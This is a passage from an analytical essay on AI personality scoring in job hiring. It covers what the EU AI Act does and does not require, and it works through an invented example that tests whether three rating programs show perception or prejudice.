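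Cited cues also help auditors, because if software repeatedly cites accents, somebody can notice the pattern and stop using the software. The nurse's talent is harder to check, because without the experiment we couldn't distinguish her from someone who likes certain faces. Few employers will run such an experiment, so they have good reason not to reject anyone on an unexplained impression. On this version of the rule, a rating without cited cues may well be accurate, but nobody should lose a job because of it until someone has tested it.

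A model's rating can be accountable even if the model doesn't cite the cues behind it. A blood test comes with no explanation, but a patient can ask about its error rate and have it repeated. A published error rate for people like the applicant, together with a right to a second assessment, might protect her better than a list of gestures. Citations help only if the model used the cues it cites. Otherwise, a detailed explanation may persuade an employer to trust a score the employer should have questioned.

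### What the EU AI Act requires

Kang and colleagues say the law has begun to enforce their standard. They write that the European Union's AI Act treats personality-based systems in hiring and education as high-risk and "mandates an explainable evidence trail for each deployed prediction". The claim about high-risk status is roughly right, but the articles of the Act closest to the claimed mandate don't require such a trail.

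Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use, not on whether it measures personality. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection. The European Commission's example is a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants for interview. The Act exempts some minor tools, such as software that schedules interviews, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people, and a personality scorer does. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In education, the Act covers only certain uses.

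These are the relevant provisions, with the dates that now apply to the uses in Annex III:

| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | Bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 12 | Requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Requires enough transparency for an employer to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
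| Article 14 | Requires that people can oversee the system and override its output | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them | 2 August 2026 |

Article 12 comes closest to requiring a record of why a rating was given, but its logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. A log could show that the software rated a candidate at 10:14 without recording the reason. Article 13 concerns what the employer can understand about the system in general.

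Article 14 of the AI Act says that the people who oversee a system should be able to interpret its output correctly, but it doesn't require each output to come with evidence. It also says they should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which is a particular risk when explanations are persuasive. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the Act.

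Article 86 does require reasons for decisions, but not for predictions. If an employer uses a high-risk system's output in a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the employer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer must then do so. "The software's sociability score counted for a fifth of your total, and you fell below the cutoff" might be enough, although it doesn't mention any behaviour.

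The duties in Articles 12 to 14 weren't in force when Kang and colleagues published their paper in May 2026. The duties were due to start that August, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this delay the amendment's most consequential change.

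The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, but applicants may not be able to rely on it yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The high-risk rules mostly won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly.

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, in Article 5(1)(f), already applies. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines give anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust as examples of emotions. Extraversion is a trait, not an emotion, so rating it doesn't by itself bring a system under the ban. But a system that infers that an applicant is afraid and then rates her as neurotic may well break it, since the guidelines count job candidates as part of the workplace.

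Asking for evidence could lead an employer into this kind of inference. Some questions in Kang and colleagues' quiz ask for the person's emotional state during a few seconds of video, and an employer could break the law by having hiring software answer such questions to support its ratings. Describing a frown is safer than naming a feeling because, under the Act's introductory text, detecting an expression or gesture counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion.

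### One hiring score, test by test

In an invented example, Maya applies for a sales job by recording a two-minute answer, and a program called Alder rates her extraversion at 4.4 out of 5. Applicants average 3.0 with a standard deviation of .7, so she is two standard deviations above average. A researcher wants to know whether the rating is a perception or a prejudice.

The researcher first needs a criterion for accuracy. She has recordings of 400 earlier applicants, along with self-reports and reports from two friends of each. Alder's ratings correlate at .30 (95% CI .21 to .39) with the average of these reports. If the company had compared the ratings with strangers' impressions instead, even a correlation of .60 would show only that Alder can predict how applicants' personalities appear to strangers.

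The next step is to compare Alder's ratings with a baseline model that uses only age, sex, ethnicity and accent. The baseline's predictions correlate at .15 with the reports and at .30 with Alder's ratings. After controlling for them, Alder's ratings still correlate with the reports at about .27, so most of Alder's accuracy doesn't come from these group differences.

The researcher then replaces Maya's living room with a plain wall. Her average rating over ten runs changes from 4.40 to 4.37, which is within Alder's usual variation. Changing her accent, but not her words or loudness, lowers it by only 0.05. The other applicants' ratings are similarly stable.

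To test whether Maya's behaviour affects her rating, the researcher lowers the volume of her voice to the average and cuts two lively asides. Her rating falls to 3.5, which removes about two-thirds of her lead over the average applicant. Cutting two dull passages of the same length lowers it by only .04, so the editing isn't responsible for the drop. Loud, lively talk also correlates at .28 with the reports of extraversion among the 400 applicants. The rating therefore depends on Maya's behaviour, and that behaviour is a valid sign of extraversion.

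Finally, the researcher checks Alder's explanation, which cites Maya's loud, lively talk and a laugh at 41 seconds. The explanation is right about her talk, which is the main cue, but removing the laugh doesn't change the rating, so the explanation is wrong about the laugh.

Two other invented programs, Birch and Cedar, also rate Maya. The table shows how the results could lead to different verdicts:

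| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with self-reports and friends' reports | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| Correlation with those reports | .30 | .12 | .20 |
| Same, controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and accent | .27 | .01 | .18 |
| Maya's rating | 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Change with a plain wall | −.03 | −.04 | −.05 |
| Change with a different accent | −.05 | +.90 | −.04 |
| Change without the loud, lively talk | −.90 | −.05 | −.06 |
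| Main cue cited | Loud, lively talk | A pause | A nod |
| Change without the cited cue | −.90 | .00 | −.02 |
| **Verdict** | **Perception** | **Prejudice** | **Neither shown** |

Birch has almost no accuracy beyond what the group differences provide. Maya's accent lowers her rating by .90 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations, while her lively talk hardly affects it. Suppose that, according to the reports, people with her accent are .1 standard deviations less extraverted. Birch then exaggerates the difference by a factor of about thirteen. Its rating lacks sufficient warrant, doesn't respond to contrary evidence and relies on a false, negative stereotype about a group. The rating is therefore a prejudice on Allport's and Begby's accounts, and on Fricker's if we leave out the requirement of emotional investment.

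Cedar might be accurate, but with only 60 applicants the confidence interval for its correlation of .20 runs from −.06 to .43. None of the edits had much effect, so the researcher doesn't know whether the rating depends on Maya's words, several behaviours that can stand in for one another, the shape of her face, or something else. More applicants and more edits might settle this, but until then the researcher shouldn't call the rating either a perception or a prejudice.

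A rating can also be a plain mistake. Suppose a program gave Maya a high rating for extraversion because she smiled, but smiling turned out to be unrelated to extraversion among the applicants. The rating would be based on a misreading of her behaviour rather than on a stereotype about a group.

All three programs cite something Maya really did, so none of their ratings, not even Birch's, is a prejudice by Kang and colleagues' definition. If the company switched off Alder's explanations, Alder's rating would become a prejudice by that definition, even though the program would still rate her in exactly the same way.

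Alder's score is still a weak basis for hiring anyone. With a correlation of .30, the best estimate is that Maya is .30 × 2 = .6 standard deviations above average in extraversion, not 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 26% chance that she is less extraverted than the average applicant.
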